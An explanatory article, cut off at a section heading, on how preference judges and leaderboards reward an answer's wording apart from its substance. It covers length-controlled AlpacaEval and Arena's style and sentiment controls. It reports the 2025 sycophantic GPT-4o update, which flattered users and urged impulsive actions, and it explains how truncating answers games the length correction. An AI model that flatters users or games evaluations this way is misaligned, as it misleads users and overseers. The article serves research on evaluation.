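# Separating trait language from substance in language models: style controls, counterfactual rewrites and behavioral tests

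## How preference scores come to reward the sound of an answer

Companies that build chatbots start with a language model, a program that learns to continue text, and then shape its answers through further training. In much of that training, a person or another language model compares answers and picks the better one. Public rankings of chatbots rely on the same kind of judgment. The judge sees an answer's wording along with its content, so the verdict can reward both substance and trait language. Substance is what an answer or action achieves apart from its wording: whether it is correct and complete, and what the model chose where it had a choice. Trait language is wording that displays a quality such as warmth, confidence or care, whether or not the model acts on it.

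In an invented example, somebody asks a chatbot why a houseplant has yellow leaves. The plain answer is "Check the soil before you water again. If it is still wet an inch down, wait a few days. Yellow lower leaves usually mean too much water." The caring answer opens with "I care deeply about getting this right, so let me be careful here" and then repeats the same three sentences. Both answers give the same advice, so if readers pick the caring answer more often, they are rewarding thirteen words of trait language. Phrases like "let me be careful" are trait markers, meaning words or phrases that a researcher can count and treat as signs of a trait.

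### From votes to scores

Developers ask people to compare answers because, as Nathan Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for one of the answers or for a tie. An answer can win without being right, because users only have to prefer it to the other one, and sometimes both are wrong.

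To turn such votes into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is a logistic regression that gives every competitor one number for strength, and it makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(caring answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of caring answer − strength of plain answer))

If the plain answer has a strength of 1.0 and the caring answer 1.5, the formula gives the caring answer a 62% chance of winning. It uses only the difference of 0.5, so strengths of 11.0 and 11.5 would give the same 62%, and equal strengths give 50%. In *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The formula has no term for the reason behind a vote, so better advice and a nicer opening sentence both count as strength.

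A leaderboard compares whole models and gives each one a strength. A reward model applies the same formula to single answers. Developers take a language model, add an output that produces one number, and adjust it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, that number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the habits of the people who voted.

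The reward model's scores then guide the chatbot's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. This step can strengthen a mild preference among voters. In the houseplant example, voters chose the caring answer only 62% of the time, but a reward model that has learned their preference scores it half a point higher every time.

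Instead of training a reward model, many teams prompt an ordinary language model to score an answer or pick the better of two. According to Lambert, these judge models tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models, but they are cheaper to set up and are now widely used for both evaluation and training.

Character training, which comes after the initial text-prediction stage, deliberately shapes a model's manner and apparent values. Anthropic added it to its chatbot Claude with the Claude 3 models, to encourage traits like curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell, who worked on the method at Anthropic, outlining how it was done. Askell wrote descriptions of traits, the model generated questions relevant to each trait and several responses to them, and then it ranked its own responses by how well they fitted the trait. Lambert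 adds that much of the work is controlling particular phrases in the training data, such as removing "Certainly". Because the ranking is based only on text, it could favor a response that talks about being thoughtful over one that is the product of more thought. As of mid-2026, too little had been published on the technique to tell how often that happens.

### An early experiment with flawed answers

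People have suspected that judges reward polish for about as long as chatbots have been ranked. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with deliberately flawed answers. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answer 40 general-knowledge questions in twelve ways each. Some answers were correct, some contained minor factual errors such as invented names or wrong numbers, and some contained major ones, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Others had the facts right but read as if a learner of English had written them, with spelling mistakes or broken grammar. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and corrected those where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

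Four groups of judges then compared the answers in pairs: 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, and two models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, the system chess players use. Elo follows the same curve as Bradley-Terry on a different scale. Ratings start at 1000, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

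| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

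GPT-4 rated answers with several minor errors 110 points above correct but short ones, which means it preferred them about 65% of the time. It even rated answers with major errors above correct but ungrammatical ones. In some of its explanations, GPT-4 noted the factual errors but still chose the longer answer. Crowd workers barely distinguished between the types of answer, and they also rated answers with major errors above correct 50-word answers.

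The experts rated answers differently, which is easy to miss in the paper's headline finding that factual errors lower ratings less than brevity or bad grammar do. They rated ungrammatical but correct answers well above answers with several factual errors, and they placed answers with major errors near the bottom. But they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so a gap of a few dozen points in their scores means little.

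Some of these preferences may reflect substance as well as style. A 50-word answer contains less than a 100-word answer, and the judge models favored length partly because their instructions told them to assess "level of detail". Bad grammar can also make advice harder to follow. The judges also agreed little with one another, with agreement between crowd and experts at 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge models are long out of date, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It established that judges giving a single overall verdict can rank a false answer above a true one, using errors that the researchers had planted.

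Wu and Aji tried to fix this by asking for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This worked fairly well with GPT-4 as the judge. On accuracy alone, the correct short answers scored 1158 and the answers with several minor errors scored 993, reversing the earlier order. The crowd workers' judgments did not improve, and Wu and Aji still reported this result in the version they published at a conference in January 2025.

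Asking judge models to score correctness separately does not guarantee that correctness will determine their overall preference. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had judge models score completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as give an overall preference. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall score, and one small model that had learned to produce long, didactic, blandly polite responses ranked above GPT-4. The correlation does not prove that style caused the preference, since a judge model that favors an answer for some other reason may also give it a high style score.

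### The GPT-4o withdrawal

Most people outside the field first saw the problem in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledged that OpenAI had relied too much on short-term feedback.

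OpenAI explained the mechanism in a longer account a few days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Before the release, the company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the favorable evaluations and user tests. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by the New York Times, adds that the version won its user tests because people came back to it more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had called it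 sycophantic beforehand.

The diagnosis is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, so the problem involved the substance of its answers as well as the wording.

A later experiment makes it more credible that users themselves reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 participants either read AI advice on an invented personal conflict or discuss a real one of their own with a chatbot. In both settings, participants who got the sycophantic version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing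 to repair the relationship. Here too, the higher-rated answers differed in what they told people as well as in how they sounded. A preference for agreement is closely related to a preference for caring phrases, but showing each requires different evidence.

### What would count as evidence

The houseplant pair is easy to interpret because the two answers differ in only one respect, whereas the answers compared in real votes differ in dozens. Suppose a more capable model gives better plant advice and also writes "I care deeply" more often. Its answers win because of the advice, so the phrase appears more often in winning answers even though it didn't help them win. Capability is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause (the phrase) and the outcome (the vote) and so distorts the apparent effect.

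The caring opening also lengthens the answer, from 27 words to 40. If readers like longer answers, part of the phrase's effect on the vote comes from the extra words. Length is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Style control adds length and other measured style features to the preference regression to estimate the models' scores with those features held equal. But holding a mediator equal removes the part of the phrase's effect that comes through it. This suits an analyst who wants to know what the phrase does at a given length, but not one who wants to know what happens when a model starts using it. Length may also stand in for a confounder such as thoroughness, if thorough answers tend to be both longer and warmer. Analysts can't tell from the votes alone which role length plays, so they have to assume something about what causes what.

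The other approach is to create the missing comparison, a plain answer that matches the caring one except that its trait language is gone. For real answers, someone has to write this counterfactual. The result is called a counterfactual rewrite, a version of a text changed in one attribute and meant to be the same in all others. A language model now usually does the rewriting, and it may change more than it was told to. For example, when told to delete the caring opening, it may also fix a typo or drop the advice to wait a few days. Such an off-target change can move the score by itself, so one method rewrites each answer twice to cancel it.

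Regressions and rewrites can both show whether the wording raises the score, but not whether it goes with the behavior. Votes on the houseplant pair can't show that either, because both answers give the same advice. Models that write "let me be careful" may really make fewer mistakes, in which case readers can reasonably trust the phrase even if it also inflates the score. But if the phrase has no connection with accuracy, it would mislead readers even if no reward model gave it extra points.

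Testing whether a model has a trait or only sounds as if it does requires a behavioral test, in which researchers give the model tasks and compare its trait language with what it gets right or chooses. A self-report, such as a questionnaire asking whether the model double-checks its work, is simpler but may be misleading, because the training that taught the model to sound careful may also have taught it to say that it double-checks. A choice-based measure infers the trait from what the model picks or does, such as whether it corrects an error that researchers have planted in its draft.

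## Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Length is the easiest style feature to measure, since a program only has to count characters. In March 2024 the maintainers of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranked chatbots with a judge model, began using a regression to correct its scores for length. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest, but later style controls build on the same idea, and the method is easy to follow because it involves only one style feature.

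### How the benchmark worked

AlpacaEval consists of 805 fairly simple instructions in English. The evaluated model answers each one, and a judge model compares its answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. From January 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo served as both baseline and judge. For each pair, the judge gives a probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run cost less than $10 and took under three minutes, so developers could repeat it throughout a model's development.

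AlpacaEval's maintainers knew early on that their judge favored long answers. They did not correct for this at first because the people they had hired to compare answers also favored them. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, people chose the longer one 64% of the time, and the first version's GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time.

Models could easily climb the public AlpacaEval leaderboard by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by adding a sentence to the prompt, either "Answer with as much detail as possible" or a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of the time against its own ordinary answers when asked for detail, and 22.9% when asked to be concise. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, about the same as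 the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but reached 24.4% when asked for detail.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, adding two terms to the difference in strength that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

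Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve as before.

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the difference in strength between the model m and the baseline b.
- **Length:** d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so each further stretch of text adds less than the one before. The coefficient φ sets how much length matters for this model.
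- **Instruction:** γ_x stands for how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b for how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison. The baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example. Models don't cause this difficulty, but including it makes the other estimates more precise.

Suppose an invented model is a little weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8, and take an instruction for which the third term is zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76 and the length term is 0.61. The sum is 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. At two standard deviations the chance is 59%. To correct for length, the analyst sets the length term to zero, which leaves −0.4 and a 40% chance. So the weaker model had been winning on length. The length-controlled win rate is the average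 of these corrected chances over all the instructions:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The length-controlled win rate is a regression's prediction for hypothetical answers, made without shortening or rewriting the real ones. It relies on the regression having the right form.

Dubois and colleagues chose a formula that keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, because the strengths cancel, the lengths are equal and tanh(0) is 0, which leaves logistic(0) = 0.5. Swapping the model and the baseline turns a win rate of 40% into 60%, because every term changes sign and logistic(−z) equals 1 − logistic(z). Dividing a win rate by answer length would break both.

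Dubois and colleagues estimated the instruction difficulties by fitting data from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fitted the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores.

### What "direct effect" means

The choice of model affects how long the answers are, and their length affects the judge's preference. Dubois and colleagues therefore treat length as a mediator, although they sometimes call it a confounder. Replacing one model with another can change the judge's preference indirectly, by changing the length of the answers, or directly, by changing anything else about them. The length-controlled win rate estimates the direct effect, which is the difference the replacement makes when the answers stay the same length as the baseline's.

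"Direct" here covers formatting, confidence and flattery as well as substance such as correctness and completeness. In the houseplant example, the correction would remove whatever the caring answer gained from being thirteen words longer. If the judge also favors the words "I care deeply", that advantage would still be counted as model strength. A model that replaced thirteen words of advice with thirteen caring words would get no correction, because its answers would be no longer than before. Dubois and colleagues point out that analysts can add terms for other style features to the regression, and Chatbot Arena later did so for formatting.

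The correction can also remove substance, since longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separated length from information by repeating GPT-4's answers so that each appeared three times. These longer answers added nothing new, and they won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when asked for more detail contained more information, as measured by conditional entropy, and won more often. Hu and colleagues conclude that length influences the judge mainly through the added information, and later experiments with rewritten answers also found smaller length effects than raw comparisons suggest. If this is right, setting the length term to zero removes some credit for useful content. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at equal length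 is a simplifying assumption.

### Resistance to gaming

Dubois and colleagues repeated the prompting test with the correction in place. These are the win rates, in percent, for four of the six models they tried:

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: ordinary | Raw: concise | Corrected: detailed | Corrected: ordinary | Corrected: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
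| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |

The baseline's scores ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The spread across the three prompts, relative to the scores, fell from 25% to 10%. But the correction worked better for some models. Mixtral's corrected score barely moved, while Claude 2.1 still gained five points when asked for detail. The older GPT-4 lost 6.4 points for being concise before the correction and 8.6 after it, although the second loss was smaller in proportion to its score. Some of these differences may be deserved, because a model asked to be brief may leave out something that matters.

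The correction also moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, up 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models that wrote about twice as much fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Correcting for length creates a new way to game the benchmark. A developer can keep the few answers that clearly beat the baseline's at a similar length and cut all the others to a few characters. The judge rejects the truncated answers, so the raw win rate collapses. But because the developer chose which answers to truncate by their quality, length now predicts quality, with short answers always losing and answers of normal length winning. The regression therefore attributes the losses to length, and they disappear when the analyst sets the length term to zero.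 When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%.

Their remedy is regularization, which penalizes large values of φ. The regression then attributes poor results to the model's weakness first and uses length only to explain what is left over. This lowered the cheat's score to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of ordinary models. The remedy is only partial, because 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score. But even without regularization the attack would have gained nothing, because every GPT-4 version on the leaderboard had a corrected score above 30% with its answers intact.

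### Agreement with a biased standard

A score can be robust to verbose prompts and still be inaccurate, so Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Across the 38 models that appeared on both, the length correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. They describe the increase as significant, but their bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

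The 0.98 correlation also depends on which models are compared, since almost any sensible benchmark can separate a very good model from a very bad one. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, found a correlation of 0.92 for 20 leading models. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.82 for nine models, and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports only 0.30 for another selection. Correlations from so few models are unreliable, but these suggest that 0.98 is not a fixed property of the benchmark.

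A more basic problem is that Arena's voters may have the same biases as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features. In AlpacaEval's own human data, a rule that always picks the longest answer agreed with the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, only slightly less often than a single human rater did (65.7%). If GPT-4 Turbo and Arena's voters both favor caring openings, models that write them will rank high on both lists, and the two rankings will agree closely even if the advice is poor.

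Assuming the rise in correlation is more than chance, GPT-4 Turbo probably overvalued length compared with Arena's voters. If the voters had liked length as much as the judge did, removing length from the judge's scores should have lowered the correlation. The correlation can't reveal a bias that the judge and the voters share.

One solution is to correct the standard as well. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with an Arena ranking that controlled for length and formatting and used only hard prompts. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.88 with this ranking, slightly below the 0.91 of MT-Bench, an older benchmark with no length correction. Because the prompts were also harder, it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.92 to 0.88 comes from the style control.

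Hu and colleagues tested the correction against the judgments of 25 people in the tech industry with expertise in language models. These raters preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the baseline's in 10.8% of cases, while the judge's win rate was 16.0% before length control and 35.2% after it. Hu and colleagues take the gap between the human and length-controlled rates as a sign that the correction is unreliable. But the raters saw answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled rate is a prediction for answers of equal length.

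Their own alternative, AdapAlpaca, allows a fairer test. GPT-4 writes reference answers in five length bands, and each answer is compared with a reference from its own band. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers 29.6% of the time in this test, much closer to 35.2%. The correction did far worse for two other models. It gave Llama 3 70B's concise answers a win rate of 25.7%, but people preferred them to references of similar length only 7.2% of the time. For Qwen1.5 72B the figures were 31.0% and 8.6%. AdapAlpaca equalizes length by shortening the reference, while the regression estimates how a longer answer from the model would do. That difference seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

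### Use since 2024

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the maintainers last updated the leaderboard in December 2024, and its top entry was built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. The leaderboard contains none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare training methods, usually on small models. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for instance, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses the length-controlled rate because it correlates with Arena, so the 2024 validation still influences how researchers judge their methods.

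The length correction can change which training method looks better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval. The paper gives the length correction as the likely reason, since the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than the comparison model's.

A correction that works for a leaderboard may also fail in training, where a reward model chooses among many answers to the same instruction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that AlpacaEval's adjustment is based on all the instructions together and need not hold within any one of them. The paper tested a different global length correction on five reward models. Across all instructions, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same instruction, the average was about 0.10 before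 and 0.12 after, and three of the five models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

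## Style and sentiment control on Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval's length correction dealt with one style feature and one judge model. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena extended the idea to human votes and to formatting. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced the method in a blog post, *Does style matter?* The group wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. It suspected that voters were rewarding length and formatting.

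### The regression

Style control adds four terms to Arena's usual Bradley-Terry model, one each for the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Models write the last three in Markdown, a set of simple symbols that the website turns into formatting.

P(A beats B) = logistic[(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

Here β is a model's strength, each z measures how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, and each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together. The style-controlled leaderboard then ranks models by β alone, as if every z were zero. Li and colleagues, who used the same method with a judge model, describe the aim as finding out what people would prefer if every answer had the same style.

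Each z starts as a proportional difference:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers because a gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens the result is 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. For the caring and plain houseplant answers, with 40 and 27 words, it is 0.19. The formula is cruder for formatting, because if only one answer contains bold text, the result is 1 whether that answer has one bold word or fifty.

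LMSYS then normalizes these differences but doesn't explain how. *RSI Arena* (2026) and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which apply the method to other votes, standardize the differences so that one unit of z is one standard deviation across all comparisons. *RSI Arena* also lists Arena's published coefficients next to its own on that scale.

The regression can separate length from strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual, the length coefficient goes up, and each model's score then excludes the estimated effect of its typical length. AlpacaEval's regression fits a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena's uses one for all of them, which treats the effect of extra length on votes as the same for every model.

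### Coefficients and rankings in 2024

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting only and with length only:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, and LMSYS called the formatting effects "second order". Leaving length out of the regression more than tripled the coefficient for lists, probably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Any feature in the regression can pick up the effect of a related feature that is left out.

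These are the ranks of six models before and after control. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank, so four of them rank sixth before control.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
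| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The changes fit LMSYS's suspicion about both puzzles. GPT-4o mini fell five places and the Claude models rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first on a subset of hard prompts. The latest ChatGPT-4o model stayed first and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second, but Grok-2, which had shared second place with them, fell to fifth. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

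Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled for length and eight when it controlled for formatting alone, even though length had the larger coefficient. How far a model moves also depends on how unusual its style is and how close its neighbors' scores are. Without a control for length, the formatting coefficients probably include some of its effect.

### Adding emoji and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression. They suspected that emotional expressiveness was winning votes, because recent models on the site seemed more expressive than earlier ones.

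Tone can't be counted like emoji, so Chen and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and give the chatbot's side one of five labels. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and the two negative labels ranged from slightly dismissive to angry or sarcastic. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. Gemini would probably label the caring houseplant answer positive, so this version of the regression comes closer to controlling for trait language itself.

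| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The length coefficient of 0.2381 means that if two equally strong models give answers that differ only in length, and one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer's chance of winning is logistic(0.2381), or 55.9%. On the Elo scale, where 400 points mean ten-to-one odds, this is an advantage of 0.2381 × 400 / ln(10), or about 41 points. If the longer answer also has one standard deviation more headers, lists and bold text, the coefficients add up to 0.3007, which raises its chance of winning to 57.5%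 and its advantage to about 52 points.

Neither blog post gives the size of a standard deviation, so readers can't convert these figures into numbers of words. If it were 0.3 on the proportional scale, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would be nearly twice as long. The caring houseplant answer would be about two thirds of a standard deviation longer than the plain one, and its length alone would give it a 54% chance of winning.

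The tone coefficients are much smaller. A one standard deviation increase in "very positive" adds about 5 Elo points, if Chen and colleagues standardized the tone labels in the same way. A complete switch from neutral to very positive would probably add more, because it changes two labels at once and turning a label on or off is a change of more than one standard deviation. Even so, their description of the effect of positive tone as "strong" seems hard to justify, since its coefficient is less than an eighth of the one for length. The emoji coefficient is close to zero.

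Controlling for length and formatting lowered the "very positive" coefficient by about a third, from 0.0419 to 0.0285, so part of the apparent reward for cheerfulness is associated with those features.

### Win rates by tone

Chen and colleagues also calculated how often answers with one tone beat answers with another. Each row gives the percentage of wins against the tone at the top of the column:

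| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers beat only negative ones. A 64% win rate corresponds to about 98 Elo points, which seems far more than the tone coefficients can explain. But these raw win rates aren't adjusted for answer length or for which model wrote each answer. The newer, more expressive models may also have been more capable, which would confound the comparison. The regression controls for this by estimating a separate strength for each model.

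Very negative answers did surprisingly well. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and rewarded the models that played along. The labels may also explain part of this. An older copy of the post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, gives an example of a "very negative" answer. A user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies, bluntly but correctly, that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. If Gemini often labeled corrections as negative, controlling for tone would also remove part of the difference between models that correct users and models that go along with them. Chen and colleagues report no check of the labels against human judgments. The five labels are also coarse. A later project, Feedback Forensics, looked at finer personality traits in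 Arena votes.

### The customized Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena, but it fell to fifth with style control switched on. Meta acknowledged that it had submitted an "experimental chat version" of the model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

Arena responded on April 8 with a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. It publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned this version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to win people's votes. Arena also promised to add the downloadable version and update its policies.

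Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta's model had the word "Experimental" in its name. But Meta had not mentioned that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. When The Verge asked about it, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat.

In a sentiment analysis published the same month, Chen and colleagues found that the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank when the regression controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone, while Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. This suggests that part of the experimental Maverick's appeal was stylistic. The drop doesn't show what Meta trained the model to do, and a model tuned to win votes may also have learned to give more useful answers.

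Style control doesn't address Meta's other advantage, which was that it could choose among many versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Vote-based scores contain some luck, so the best of 27 scores will usually be too high even if all the variants are equally good. LMArena, the company behind the site, disputed some of the paper's other figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

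### Over-adjustment

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational rather than experimental. Length and quality may be correlated for reasons that the regression doesn't account for. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Controlling for length then removes some of the credit for the reasoning, a problem statisticians call over-adjustment.

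A third houseplant answer gives the plain advice and adds, "Roots in soggy soil run out of oxygen, and the leaves turn yellow." That sentence is thirteen words long, the same as the caring opening, so the regression gives both 40-word answers the same length term, even though only one uses the extra words to explain something.

The same thing can happen to a whole model. Suppose model A explains its advice and model B doesn't, which makes A's answers one standard deviation longer. Voters like explanations and don't care about length, so A wins 55.9% of the time. Because answers with explanations are longer across the whole site, the regression assigns length a coefficient of 0.2381. Once the regression controls for length, the two models have the same score, and A loses the 41-point Elo lead it had earned by being more helpful.

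Now suppose that voters like length itself and A only pads its advice. The votes, lengths and coefficients could all be the same as before, but the correction would now be right. The regression can't distinguish the two cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with AlpacaEval, answers with repeated text lost and answers with added information won, which suggests that length is often a proxy for content. But they tested a judge model, and Arena's voters may differ.

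*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) provides an example of over-adjustment. It reports that a model trained for a particular response style made certain disclosures about 22 percentage points less often than the original model. The researchers first tried to adjust for answer length, but the style training had changed that length, so the adjustment removed part of the effect they were trying to measure.

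The researchers then ran an experiment in which they told each version of the model to aim for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and compared the answers by assigned rather than actual length. Differences in assigned length reproduced most of the gap. The researchers conclude that length is enough to produce most of the gap, but not that the style training worked through length.

In 2024, LMSYS promised "prospective randomized trials" of length, Markdown and other features in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang. There is no sign that the trials took place. Chen and colleagues still called their analysis observational in April 2025, and the copy of the post on Arena's current website still presents the trials as a future plan. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't mention any.

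The effect of formatting looks easy to test, since Arena could remove headers and bold text from a random half of the answers before showing them to voters. The effect of length would be harder to test, because someone would have to shorten answers without removing anything useful.

### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

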